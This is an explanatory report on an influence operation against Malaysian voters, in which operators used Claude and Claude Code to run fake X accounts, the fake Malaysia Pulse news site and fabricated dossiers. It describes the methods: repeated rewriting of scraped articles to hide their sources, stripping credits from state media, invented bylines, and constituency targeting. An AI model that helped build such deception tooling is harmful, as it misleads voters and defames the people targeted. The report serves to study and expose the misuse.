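# The Claude-powered influence operation aimed at Malaysian voters and linked to an Istanbul company

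## What did Anthropic report, and what background does the case need?

On 10 September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that it had removed an account through which people had used its AI model, Claude, to build and run a commercial platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about a thousand fake accounts on the social network X, a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, a set of fabricated dossiers and a system for targeting voters by constituency. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri (BBS), a technology company in Istanbul, which it says sold access to it. BBS denies involvement, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026), and Anthropic has not named who, if anyone, paid for the work.

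Anthropic labels the case GTG-84005. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's internal designation for an actor it has observed abusing AI. Anthropic has not publicly identified the operators, the people who used the account.

### Influence operations and the firms that sell them

Anthropic defines an influence operation as an effort to manipulate public discourse with the intent to deceive people or sway them covertly, typically while hiding its origin, its sponsor or how its parts are coordinated. This concealment separates it from ordinary campaigning. A party that buys advertisements under its own name also wants to change minds, but voters can see who is behind the message and discount it accordingly. Anthropic gives the example of a hundred social media accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and all push the same political view for a week. The opinions are not anyone's real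 views, and the accounts don't show who runs them.

In influence-as-a-service, a private firm sells influence operations to clients. The client gets a capability that it could not or would not build itself, and can plausibly deny involvement. An investigator may therefore find the seller without learning who the buyer was. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic has named a seller, which disputes the claim, but has not named a buyer.

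Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, which produce text and code in response to written instructions. Claude Code is a tool that lets Claude write and run software. The operators used Claude to produce text, including rewritten news articles and the dossiers, which are documents styled as intelligence reports that make allegations against a person or group. They used Claude Code to build dashboards for managing the fake accounts and counting the likes and views those accounts generated. One dashboard setting fixed how many artificial views a given target should receive. These are views that controlled accounts or software produce without anyone reading the post.

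### What the September 2026 report covers

The Malaysian case is one of nine influence operation cases in Anthropic's report on misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Hacking takes up much of the report, which also covers surveillance, fraud and scams, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. The organisers of the influence operations included governments, state media, private firms and, in one case, an opposition movement in exile. Together they targeted audiences on six continents. Anthropic chose the cases in the report as the most notable and novel it had found, so they are a poor guide to how common any kind of misuse is.

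The case was easy to miss in coverage outside Malaysia and Turkey. ThePrint's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story from the day Anthropic published its report, opened with suspected Russian espionage and Chinese firms accused of copying Claude's capabilities. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covered the hacking and distillation cases at length but did not mention Malaysia.

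As the maker of an AI model, Anthropic may see an influence operation's planning, choice of targets and drafting, while a social network usually notices the operation after its posts are already circulating. Anthropic can't directly see what happens to the material once it leaves Claude, so it then depends on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting.

Anthropic's account of the Malaysian platform therefore combines stronger and weaker evidence. Anthropic could directly observe what the operators asked Claude to write or build. The engagement figures on the dashboards, which ran into the millions for one senior official's account, come from the operators' own tools, and Anthropic says it cannot verify them. Press coverage adds less confirmation than its volume suggests. Koh (2026), in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic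 finds*, for instance, relays Anthropic's findings to Malaysian readers, and the articles that repeat the figure of a thousand accounts all rely on one source. Anthropic did publish indicators for the case, which are technical traces such as domains, server addresses and account names that others can use to recognise the operation and check parts of the report.

Anthropic rates how far an operation spread using the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure associated with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Category One is content that stays within a single community on a single platform, and higher categories mark wider exposure. Anthropic placed the Malaysian operation in Category Two because its assets were on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had spread into authentic communities.

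### Malaysia before its 16th general election

Malaysia's lower house, the Dewan Rakyat, has 222 members, each elected by winning the most votes in a single constituency. A general election is in effect 222 separate contests, so anyone selling campaign tools has a reason to profile each constituency individually.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim governs through a broad coalition, often called the unity government. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia GE16*, put his support at 150 MPs in early September 2026. With three seats vacant, a simple majority is 110, so he could lose 40 MPs and still have one. Anwar's own alliance, Pakatan Harapan, shares power with Barisan Nasional, a bloc of 30 MPs led by the Malay nationalist party UMNO, and with regional parties from the Borneo states. The main opposition alliance is Perikatan Nasional, led by the Islamist party PAS.

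By the time Anthropic published, the division between government and opposition had become less clear. Barisan Nasional had just done well in two state elections, in Johor in July and Negeri Sembilan in August, with PAS as a new ally. UMNO's president, Zahid Hamidi, who is also Anwar's deputy prime minister, was openly pressing for an early national vote. This context matters for interpreting reactions to the case. On 11 September, Neow Choo Seong demanded to know why a private technology company had found the operation before Malaysia's authorities did. He is the communications director of Barisan Nasional, which is formally part of the government.

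Anthropic names race, religion and royalty as the fault lines that the platform targeted, but doesn't explain why they matter. Malaysians call them the "3R" issues. The federal constitution ties them together, so an insult to one can easily be taken as an insult to the other two. Malays are the largest group in the country, which also has large Chinese and Indian minorities and the indigenous peoples of Sabah and Sarawak. The constitution defines a Malay partly as a person who professes Islam, and it makes Islam the religion of the federation. It also makes the king responsible for safeguarding the "special position" of the Malays and of the natives of Sabah and Sarawak. Nine hereditary state rulers elect the king from among themselves for a five-year term, and each ruler is ordinarily the head of Islam in his own state.

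These themes are also sensitive because of past violence. In May 1969, days after a general election, fighting between Malays and Chinese in Kuala Lumpur killed 196 people by the official count. The government later widened the sedition law to cover questioning the Malays' special position and the rulers' sovereignty. Fabricated material on these themes risks provoking violence in Malaysia as well as changing a few votes.

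The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) regulates telecommunications, broadcasting and online services, and it also asks platforms to remove content. Service providers took down 40,214 pieces of bullying-related content at its request between 1 January and 15 November 2026, according to The Star's *Over 40,000 bullying-related posts taken down this year, Dewan Rakyat told* (2026).

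The MCMC is looking into Anthropic's findings, but it is also the agency from which, according to Anthropic, the operators sought a contract. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) describes that attempt as unsuccessful, while Anthropic says only that it found no evidence of success. The commission denies any involvement in what Anthropic described.

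As of 25 November 2026, Anwar had not called the election. Parliament dissolves automatically when its term ends in December 2027, and a vote must follow within 60 days. Anwar's rivals had hoped to force an election by defeating the 2027 budget. A defeat would have shown that he no longer commanded the house, and he would have had to resign or dissolve it. But the budget had reached its committee stage by 23 November. Two days later, Anwar said that the election must take place before February 2028 and suggested that it could come before or after National Day on 31 August 2027. The Star's *GE16 likely 'before or after' National Day 2027, says PM Anwar* (2026) and Malaysiakini's *GE16 likely before or after National Day 2027, says PM* (2026) both reported the remark.

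On that timetable, Anthropic exposed the platform roughly a year before the national vote, so there is no national result yet that could show its effects. The two state elections in July and August fell within the period the report covers, but Anthropic does not connect the platform with either.

### Timeline

- 10 May 2026: Someone registered the domain of Malaysia Pulse. This is the only exact date that Anthropic gives for the operation's own activity.
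- 10 September 2026: Anthropic published its report.
- 11 September 2026: The MCMC denied taking part in any of the activities described and said that they lay outside its functions and mandate. Haizan (2026), in *Laporan Anthropic*, quotes the statement in Malay. The commission also said that it took the matter seriously and was examining it, according to The Star's *MCMC takes Anthropic report seriously, reviewing issues raised* (2026).
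- By 12 September 2026: The Turkish company had issued its own denial. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*, from a Turkish technology site, adds that the company spoke of a similarity of names.
- 15 September 2026: Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) carried a broader denial, in which the company rejected any involvement, knowledge or approval.
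- 21 October 2026: Allegations of fake social media support for Anwar came up in Parliament. Amirudin, a vice-president of Anwar's party, PKR, avoided a call for the prime minister to address them and asked for guidelines on AI, as Sheik Mazrul (2026), in *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations*, reported.
- 4 November 2026: Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil said that the MCMC was seeking further information from Anthropic, according to The Star's *MCMC quizzing Anthropic on voter manipulation claim, says Fahmi* (2026).
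- 11 November 2026: Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching gave Parliament an answer on the inquiry that an opposition MP would later describe as identical to her next one.
- 18 November 2026: Parliament again heard that the commission was seeking details from the company. The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) refers to the operation as an alleged "foreign-linked" one.
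- 23 November 2026: Teo told the Dewan Rakyat that the inquiry had made no further progress because Anthropic had not yet replied, as Morden (2026), in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, reported. She asked MPs who had evidence to hand it to Parliament or the MCMC, according to The Star's *Report AI political manipulation, Teo tells MPs* (2026).
- 25 November 2026: Anwar gave his latest indication of the election date.

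Anthropic has not disclosed when the account opened, when its systems first detected it or when it imposed the ban. The ban probably fell between mid-May and the end of August 2026, because the operators were already running Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from May, and the report covers only activity that Anthropic had disrupted by August. This is an inference that Anthropic has not confirmed. The company also has not dated the request for artificial views on the prime minister's account or the approach to the MCMC. If investigators in Malaysia had a date for that approach, they would know which months of the commission's correspondence to search.

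## How did the platform profile voters in 222 constituencies?

The operators loaded what Anthropic describes as real census and electoral data into the platform, along with "millions of voter records". They then used Claude to build a system that profiled and targeted voters one constituency at a time. The targeting covered all 222 and centred on the "3R" issues of race, religion and royalty. Anthropic has not published a sample profile or a list of the fields in one, so outsiders can't tell whether a profile consisted of text, percentages or a score.

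### Profiles of places and profiles of people

A district profile describes a constituency's voters as a group. It might record that 62% are Malay, that half are under 40 and that the sitting MP won by 10,000 votes. Campaigns use this information to decide where to spend money and which subjects to raise. A personal profile might list a named voter's age, address, benefits and probable party choice, which helps campaigns decide whom to contact and what to tell them.

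Anthropic's account suggests that the platform profiled constituencies. The phrase "profile and target voters" could refer to profiles of constituencies or individuals, but the constituency is the only unit Anthropic reports. Koh used the word "micro-targeting", which often means tailoring messages to individuals, but also applied it to profiles of constituencies.

The voter records concern individuals, so the operators may have had enough data to build personal profiles. They could also have used the records only for counts, such as the number of voters of each age in a district, since a Malaysian identity card number begins with the holder's date of birth. Anthropic reports no scores for individual voters and no messages written for them. Public posts on X and website articles also give an operator no obvious way to reach only the residents of one constituency.

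Race is the easiest of the three themes to measure. Malays are Muslim by legal definition, so the Malay share of a district also gives a minimum for its Muslim share. The census does not measure loyalty to the rulers, so the operators would have had to guess at it, perhaps from ethnicity or from the state, since only nine of the 13 states have a hereditary ruler.

### A worked example: Bandar Tun Razak

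Most of a district profile can be built from public data. DOSM, Malaysia's statistics department, released population data by parliamentary constituency for the first time with the 2020 census. It also publishes average household income for each of the 222 constituencies. *The Malaysian Election Corpus*, a public research dataset, supplies matching boundaries and election results, and the paper *The Malaysian Election Corpus (MECo)* (2025) explains how to join them to census data. Tindak Malaysia (2022), an electoral reform group, has compiled the ethnicity, age and sex of voters by polling district, a subdivision of a constituency.

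Bandar Tun Razak, an urban seat in Kuala Lumpur, is an example of how an analyst can use such figures. Anthropic has not said what the platform recorded about it.

| Bandar Tun Razak | 2018 election | 2022 election |
|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 83,650 | 119,185 |
| Malay voters | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Chinese voters | 29.1% | 26.9% |
| Indian voters | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| Turnout | 85.1% | 78.7% |
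| Vote for Pakatan Harapan | 58.6% | 46.7% |
| Vote for Barisan Nasional | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| Vote for PAS (2018) or Perikatan Nasional (2022) | 11.2% | 36.2% |

The electorate grew by more than 35,000 after Malaysia lowered the voting age to 18 and began registering voters automatically. In 2022 about 28% of the voters were under 30 and half were under 40, so many had little or no voting history.

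Pakatan Harapan, the prime minister's alliance, also benefited greatly from a divided opposition in this seat. Its candidate won by 9,817 votes, but Perikatan Nasional and Barisan Nasional together took 49,545 votes to her 43,476. A joint candidate who kept all of both blocs' voters would have won. This is useful to know now that Barisan Nasional and PAS are cooperating in state elections, and working it out requires no information about any individual.

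The Malay share rose by one point between the two elections, while Pakatan Harapan's share of the vote fell by almost 12 points, so the ethnic figures explain less than they seem to. Part of the reason for the fall may be that the MP who won the seat for Pakatan Harapan in 2018 had defected and stood for Perikatan Nasional in 2022, which a profile based on ethnicity alone would not include.

### Why district averages don't show how a person votes

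Inferring how individuals behave from the average of their group or district is known as the ecological fallacy. A little arithmetic shows how much room the averages leave. Suppose that every ethnic group in Bandar Tun Razak turned out at the same rate in 2022. Let *m* be the share of Malay voters who chose Pakatan Harapan and *n* the share of all other voters who did. The published totals then require that

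0.621 × *m* + 0.379 × *n* = 0.467

If every non-Malay voter backed Pakatan Harapan, *n* is 1 and *m* is about 14%. If none did, *n* is 0 and *m* is about 75%. Every value of *n* between 0 and 1 fits the totals equally well, with a corresponding value of *m* between those two percentages.

Analysts narrow the range by comparing many small areas with different ethnic mixes, a method called ecological inference. Ong Kian Ming, a former MP, used this method on 2022 election results from polling streams, the groups into which officials divide voters at a polling station. According to a summary from ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, he estimated national support for Pakatan Harapan at 95% among Chinese, 86% among Indian and 11% among Malay voters.

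If his Chinese and Indian figures held in Bandar Tun Razak, those two groups supplied about 33 of the 46.7 percentage points Pakatan Harapan won there. The remainder implies that between 18% and 22% of Malay voters in the seat supported it, about twice the national estimate. A canvasser who treated every Malay resident as an opponent would therefore be wrong about roughly one in five. This estimate would have told the campaign something new, but it depends on assuming that Chinese and Indian voters in this seat behaved like those elsewhere.

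Malaysian analysts know these limits. *State constituency and local differences in voter support*, published by DAP, a party in Pakatan Harapan, uses Bangi, a seat in Selangor, to argue that ethnic voting varies even within a constituency. A columnist in Malaysiakini advises reading such estimates alongside surveys, focus groups and studies that follow the same people over time. The choice of method can also change a conclusion. Another Malaysiakini analysis combined the 2022 polling-station results with age data from the electoral roll and found that commentators had overstated Perikatan Nasional's gains among young voters.

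Even the ethnic shares are estimates. Tindak Malaysia calculated its own percentages and notes that no official ethnic data exist. The Malay share of voters in Bangi is 51.5% in one published figure and 48.6% in another, so it is unclear whether Malays are a majority there. If Claude turned numbers like these into confident descriptions of what voters in a constituency fear or resent, those descriptions were no more reliable than the estimates.

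### Where could the voter records have come from?

Anthropic does not say where the millions of voter records came from. The simplest possibility is the electoral roll, which the Election Commission sells to political parties and a few other kinds of organisation. Chapree (2021), in *Database Seller Strikes Again*, reports that the complete roll for the 2018 election covered 14,940,624 voters and cost RM60,520.20, or less than half a sen per voter. The commission also sold it in parts, priced according to the number of voters in each area. A party that had bought the roll could have passed it to a contractor, in which case the records might help identify the client, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

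The operators could also have bought data from a criminal. In February 2021 a seller on an online marketplace advertised a database of 10 million Malaysian voters, sorted by birth year from 1950 to 1996. According to Chapree, the seller claimed to have names, identity card numbers and addresses, and the screenshots also showed each voter's locality and constituencies. Four days after the listing appeared, the Election Commission had not issued a statement about it.

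A second listing appeared in April 2022 and drew wider attention that November. Dissent (2022) reported in *Personal info of 800,000 voters compromised by alleged breach of EC database* that it offered 67 gigabytes of data on 800,000 voters, supposedly from the Election Commission's database, for US$2,000. The home minister called the claims untrue and said the commission released only information such as names and identity card numbers. Tech Wire Asia's *‘X’ marks the MySPR election database, found for sale online* mentions a larger leak, in which sellers on the dark web offered personal financial data on 22 million Malaysians from the National Registration Department.

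These cases show that people were offering Malaysian voter and identity data for sale, but not that every seller had the data he advertised. Nothing connects any of the listings to this platform.

The platform's voter data may also have come from private campaign databases. In Tactical Tech's *Malaysia*, the Malaysian journalist Boo Su-Lyn found that consultants and technology firms were profiling voters for several campaigns before the 2018 election, and that some of them had collected the political leanings of millions of Malaysians. Such data would be more useful to an influence operation than the electoral roll, which lists eligible voters but not their political views.

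Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by publishing the field names, without releasing anyone's data. Names, identity card numbers and voting districts would be consistent with the roll or a leaked copy of it. Telephone numbers, incomes or party preferences would mean the operators had at least one other source.

### Where ordinary analysis ended and deception began

None of the calculations above is deceptive. Parties, academics and journalists publish this kind of work after every election. Malaysiakini's *Sabah 2025 results Part 2*, for instance, uses the electoral roll to estimate how ethnic groups voted in the state of Sabah and presents its findings as preliminary. If a party learns from such an article that it is losing young Malay voters, it may well change its message, but it does so under its own name.

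Detailed personal data can make a campaign intrusive without making it deceptive. An UMNO leader told Boo that the party had obtained lists of aid recipients from government agencies and used them to remind individuals how much they had received under its rule. UMNO also said it had obtained lists of patients at public hospitals. Voters had good reason to object to this use of their records, but they knew which party was contacting them.

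In the Malaysian case, the deception lay in the fake accounts, fake news site and dossiers that the operators attached to the profiles. They also presented the platform itself as a tool against disinformation. An honest campaign might learn from a profile that a constituency cares about religious schooling and publish a policy on it. These operators could use the same profile to decide where a false story about religion would do the most damage, and readers would have no way to know who was spreading it or why. Anthropic has not published an example of a post traced to a specific constituency's profile, so it remains unclear how closely the parts of the operation worked together.

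### Does tailoring a political message make it more persuasive?

The commercial case for profiling depends on tailored messages being more persuasive than a single good message for everyone. Experiments only modestly support this idea.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports the most direct test of microtargeting with a language model. An application passed participants' answers about their demographics and politics to GPT-4, which immediately wrote each of them a message on one of four political issues. Other participants read a GPT-4 message written without personal data. Across 8,587 people, the generic messages raised support for the position by an average of 6.2 percentage points and the tailored ones by 4.8, a difference small enough to be chance. Using more personal attributes, or different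 ones, did not help.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) got a better result for tailoring in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They tested a set of existing messages and used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom, rather than writing a message for each person. When all the messages concerned the same policy, this beat the alternative strategies by 70% or more on average. But most of the advantage came from one of the two policies they studied, and matching on more than one personal trait brought no further gain. A 70% improvement can also be small in absolute terms, adding 1.4 points to an effect of two percentage points.

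Tailoring can only help if people respond differently to the same message, and often their responses don't differ much. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small...*, showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign to 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The average effects on how people viewed the candidates and intended to vote were small, and similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

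Tailoring may work better in conversation than in a single message. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between humans. Without those facts, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant. However, the study compared GPT-4 with human debaters, not with a good generic message. In a much larger set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that training and prompting a model to persuade mattered more than giving it personal information.

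Work from 2026 has not settled the disagreement. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that messages fitted to personality or values can outperform generic ones, while other large studies find little benefit over strong generic prompts. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) favours tailoring, but it studies replies to harmful posts, which are quite different from election messages. The closest parallel to a covert campaign is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

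Many of these experiments used models that are now old, which is one reason for caution. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even the broader studies of conversational persuasion stopped at models such as GPT-4.5 and did not test AI directly against real campaign material. Newer models may well persuade better, but that would not necessarily favour tailored messages, since a better model also writes better generic ones.

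The Malaysian platform had a further handicap if it worked only with district profiles. The experiments gave the persuader facts about each reader, whereas a constituency profile gives averages for tens of thousands of people. In Bandar Tun Razak, nearly four in ten voters are not Malay, and some of them might react against a post written to alarm Malay voters. But Tappin and colleagues' results suggest that one trait captures most of the benefit of targeting. If so, an operator who knew only a reader's ethnicity would lose little.

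District profiles are more clearly useful for choosing where to campaign. In Bentong, a seat in the state of Pahang, Pakatan Harapan beat Barisan Nasional in 2022 by 692 votes out of 66,657. Barisan Nasional would have won if 347 Pakatan Harapan voters, about one in 190 of all those who voted, had switched to it. An effect too small to matter nationally could decide a seat that close, provided that the messages reached voters there.

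## What was Malaysia Pulse, and what were the fabricated dossiers?

The operators used Claude for both Malaysia Pulse, their fake news site, and the dossiers. Many of the site's articles began as real news reports, but Anthropic says the operators made up the dossiers' allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations.

### How other outlets' reporting became Malaysia Pulse articles

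For Malaysian news, the operators began by scraping legitimate outlets, using software to copy text from their web pages automatically. This gave them a steady supply of current stories without employing a reporter. Even if they knew little about Malaysian politics, they could fill the site with the subjects Malaysians were discussing that day, because editors at real newspapers had already chosen them.

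Claude then rewrote each story several times. Anthropic doesn't explain the repeated rewriting, but its most likely purpose was to hide where the stories came from. Anyone can trace a copied article by searching for one of its sentences. Each rewrite moves the wording further from the source while keeping the events, names and dates that make the story believable.

Rewriting can also change a story's meaning, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a newspaper reports that auditors have questioned a council's spending and that the council disputes their figures. If the first rewrite omits the council's reply, a second rewrite based on it can't restore the reply, and the disputed finding may read like an established one. Anthropic does not say that Claude slanted the Malaysian articles. It did find deliberate slanting in another case, in which the operator of about 70 fake news sites used Claude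 to rewrite the same story in opposite ideological directions. Anthropic has not published a Malaysia Pulse article beside its original, so outsiders can't tell whether the rewriting changed facts and tone or only the wording.

The operators published the articles under the names of invented journalists. Readers take a byline to mean that a particular person reported the story and will answer for mistakes. In the 70-site case, Anthropic found that fake bylines made each site look like a local newsroom with its own staff, and they would have served the same purpose here. They also meant that anyone with a complaint about an article had no real reporter to contact.

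For some foreign news, the operators republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets and removed references to the state source, so that the articles looked like independent Malaysian reporting. Anthropic names the Russian-based broadcaster TV BRICS, the Russian state news services Sputnik and RIA, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and China's international television network CGTN. It does not say whether Claude also rewrote these articles, or how many there were.

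Some descriptions of the site are looser than this. Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) opens by saying that the operation involved "fabricating news". Anthropic is partly responsible for this, because one line of its account says the operators used Claude "to rewrite and launder fake news", although its description of the process starts with legitimate reporting. The outlet and its journalists were certainly fabricated, but it is less clear whether any of the stories were. Anthropic's report describes another operation in which one person in Bangladesh used Claude to generate about 300 false narratives and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", but it makes no comparable finding about Malaysia Pulse.

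Anthropic names only one news site, Malaysia Pulse, but Malaysia's communications ministry later referred to fake news websites in the plural, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP on a Danish fact-checking site. Anthropic calls Malaysia Pulse "one of the pages behind the operation" and lists more than one domain under the operators' control, but it does not identify any of the others as a news site.

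### Why accurate stories can still deceive

Readers rarely check a news story themselves and rely on the outlet to check it. Malaysia Pulse misled them about its identity, and would have done so even if every sentence on the site had been accurate.

Coverage of the South China Sea, where China and Malaysia have overlapping claims, shows why an article's source matters. An assessment of Malaysia by the Cyfluence Research Center, which studies online influence campaigns, finds that Chinese officials and state media repeatedly stress China's efforts to keep the peace in the area. Most Malaysians are sceptical. In the centre's online survey, completed in August 2025, 56.6% of respondents held China mainly responsible for the tensions, and a survey by the Malaysian pollster Merdeka Center found 55%. Malaysians who read a Xinhua article about Chinese patrols can therefore allow for its origin,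 but they have no reason to do so if the same article appears under a Malaysian-sounding byline.

An accurate article can also mislead by omission. The Cyfluence assessment discusses a post about Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 by the radio service of Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency. The post said the aircraft "was shot down in Ukraine in 2014" but did not mention the international finding that Russian-backed separatists were responsible. The omission is weak evidence of Russian influence on Bernama, since a short post has to leave out a great deal. But an editor who wanted to protect Russia could write the same sentence, and readers would judge it differently if they knew that a Russian state outlet had supplied it.

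Accurate stories also help hide a false one. If three of a site's 100 articles are false and a careful reader checks ten at random, the chance that all ten are accurate is (90 × 89 × 88) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98), or about 73%. A reader who found no errors would probably conclude that the site was reliable and might later believe one of the false articles. Nobody has shown that Malaysia Pulse used its ordinary stories this way, but the tactic is one reason to build such a site well before an election.

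Researchers in Singapore have had the same difficulty. *Inauthentic Local Lifestyle and News Websites and the Challenge for Media Literacy* (2024), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, examined a website whose content showed no conclusive sign of information manipulation. It recommended continuing to watch the site in case it began to cover Singapore's politics, and warned that readers can't assume a site is trustworthy just because it looks like a benign and accurate local news outlet.

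Malaysia Pulse's domain was less than four months old at the end of August 2026, when the period covered by Anthropic's report closed, so the site had had little time to win anyone's trust. The operators may have meant to build up an ordinary-looking archive before the general election and use it later, but Anthropic has not published any such plan.

### The YouTube channel and the lack of outside checks

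Anthropic also linked a YouTube channel to the operation. The channel's only video appeared a few weeks after the operators' news domain was registered, which would put it in late May or June 2026. Anthropic calls the channel inauthentic and links to an archived copy, but in its account of the case it does not describe the video or say how many people watched it.

Anthropic links the channel to the operation but does not say that Claude helped make it. *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA* (Vila Camino, 2026), which carries a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, does list the channel among the things that the operators allegedly used Claude to develop. Claude could have written a script or a description for the video. One video is too little to suggest a working broadcast arm, and the operators may have been testing the format or may have dropped it.

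Others can use the archived copy to confirm that the channel existed, but not who ran it, because that depends on evidence Anthropic holds. Anthropic published the website's technical indicators and an image of the site, and no outside researcher appears to have published an examination of it.

Researchers could examine the site without Anthropic's help if enough of it survives in web archives. They could match its articles with earlier reports in Malaysian newspapers, look for traces of the named journalists elsewhere, and count how many articles came from each foreign source. This would show what share of the site was political and whether the rewriting changed the facts. It would also help explain why the operators wanted Russian and Chinese state material, a question Anthropic leaves open.

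### Were the Russian and Chinese articles propaganda or filler?

The articles may have had a political purpose. The operators may have wanted Malaysians to absorb Russian and Chinese views without recognising them as such, perhaps because someone was paying for it. The main evidence is the removal of the state sources. Anthropic describes the same aim in a separate case involving Russian state media, where people used a chain of outlets to make Russian claims look independently reported.

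A disguised local outlet would also fit a pattern researchers had already described in the region. The Cyfluence Research Center divides Chinese online influence in Malaysia into three tiers. State media set out the message, officials and embassies spread it, and an outer group of fake accounts and sympathetic commentators repeats it as if independently. Fake news sites had also targeted Malaysians before. RSIS's *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024) investigated five sites in what it calls the Haixun Network, after the company Shanghai Haixun. Their domain names suggested independent outlets in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Turkey, and the Malaysian one combined "malay" and "daily".

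The articles may instead have been filler. A new site that claims to cover the news needs a foreign section, and state outlets publish a lot of free English-language copy. The operators would have had a reason to remove the sources even if they cared nothing for Russia or China, because a page full of Xinhua credits would not look like the work of Malaysia Pulse's own staff. They were already putting false names on Malaysian reporting, and hiding where the foreign articles came from may have been part of the same routine.

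According to the Cyfluence assessment, China can address much of the Malaysian population openly and does not have to rely on covert means. This does not rule out a covert Chinese purpose. Eight Chinese state outlets, including Xinhua, have a combined 79 million followers on X and Instagram, although that figure does not show how many are in Malaysia. The Chinese embassy's Chinese-language Facebook page has about 149,000 followers. A website a few months old, with no known readership, would have added very little to this reach.

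Russia would have had more to gain from a disguised outlet. The Cyfluence researchers describe its reach in Malaysia as modest, with an embassy account on X that goes quiet for long periods and other official channels that publish mainly in Russian. But Russian outlets can also reach Malaysian media openly. Bernama has formal cooperation agreements with Sputnik, TV BRICS and Rossiya Segodnya, the state media group that owns Sputnik and RIA. The agreements provide for exchanges of content, so a story credited to Sputnik would not be unusual in a Malaysian newsroom.

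Anthropic does not choose between these readings, and it reports no contact between the operators and either government. The filler explanation requires fewer assumptions, since everything else Anthropic describes concerned Malaysian politics and a new site needed content. The choice of articles would be better evidence than the removal of their sources. A run of pieces on Ukraine and the South China Sea would point to a political purpose, while a mixture of sport, science and company news would suggest filler. If the operators also took foreign news from agencies such as Reuters, the state outlets may simply have been some of the many sources they copied from.

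Both explanations could be partly right. The operators could have started using state articles because they were free and later offered the site to a customer who liked its content. No published evidence points to this.

### The dossiers

Anthropic has published much less about the dossiers. It says the operators used Claude to repeatedly revise a series of them containing allegations against named individuals. It has not released the text, named the targets or said what the allegations were. This spares the targets more publicity for claims that appear to have no basis, but it means nobody outside the company can check the claims.

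The dossier format suits false accusations because readers expect an intelligence report, unlike a newspaper article, to conceal its sources. A dossier with no evidence may therefore look properly discreet. The official style also suggests that trained analysts have already weighed the claims.

Anthropic says in its summary of the case that the operators "entirely made up" the allegations. In its key findings it makes a weaker claim, that its model researched the allegations against named individuals and could not corroborate them. This does not prove that the operators made them up. The events could have happened in private and left no public record, or the model could have missed documents that were offline, behind a paywall or in a language it searched poorly.

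Anthropic may have better grounds for saying the allegations were fabricated, because it could see what the operators asked for. A request to invent an accusation would show this, but Anthropic has not published one. Claude did identify one dossier as material for political defamation, which is relevant evidence but only a model's judgement of a document. The public evidence supports calling the allegations unsubstantiated. That is reason enough not to believe or repeat them, because the people who made them offered no known proof and were running a thousand fake accounts at the time.

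### Did the operators publish the dossiers?

Nothing Anthropic has published shows that the dossiers appeared on Malaysia Pulse or in posts by the fake accounts. Anthropic lists the accounts, the news outlet and the dossiers as three parts of the operation, and The Straits Times also describes them separately.

Two passages in its account come close to saying that the operators circulated the dossiers. The first is a statement that the operators generated them "to spread false allegations", which gives the purpose but doesn't establish that they carried it out. The second is a caption that describes the fake accounts as "reposting and sharing content from the platform". The caption does not mention dossiers, and the content could have included Malaysia Pulse articles or almost anything else the operators produced.

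Bianet's opening summary lists "smearing rivals" among the operation's activities. This suggests more than Anthropic has shown, because the dossiers may never have reached anyone outside the operation. The Malaysian ministry was more cautious in the passage that Tjekdet quotes. It listed the targeting system, the accounts, the news sites and "related components", but did not name the dossiers.

The operators could also have used the dossiers privately, for instance by giving them to a client, a journalist or an official. This would have left no trace on X or a news site, and Anthropic might not have seen it either. There is no public evidence that it happened.

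Outsiders can search the archived website and the listed accounts for attacks on opposition politicians, but they cannot tell whether a hostile post came from a dossier without the dossiers' text. Anthropic could compare the posts with the dossiers itself and publish the result without repeating the allegations or naming the people they concern.

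## What did the thousand fake X accounts do, and did the operation reach real voters?

The fake X accounts were the part of the platform best placed to show its material to Malaysians. Anthropic puts the number of accounts the platform managed at "roughly a thousand" in its summary of the case and "over 1,000" in its key findings. Anthropic doesn't say how many were active at once or how many X had already suspended.

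### What the accounts did

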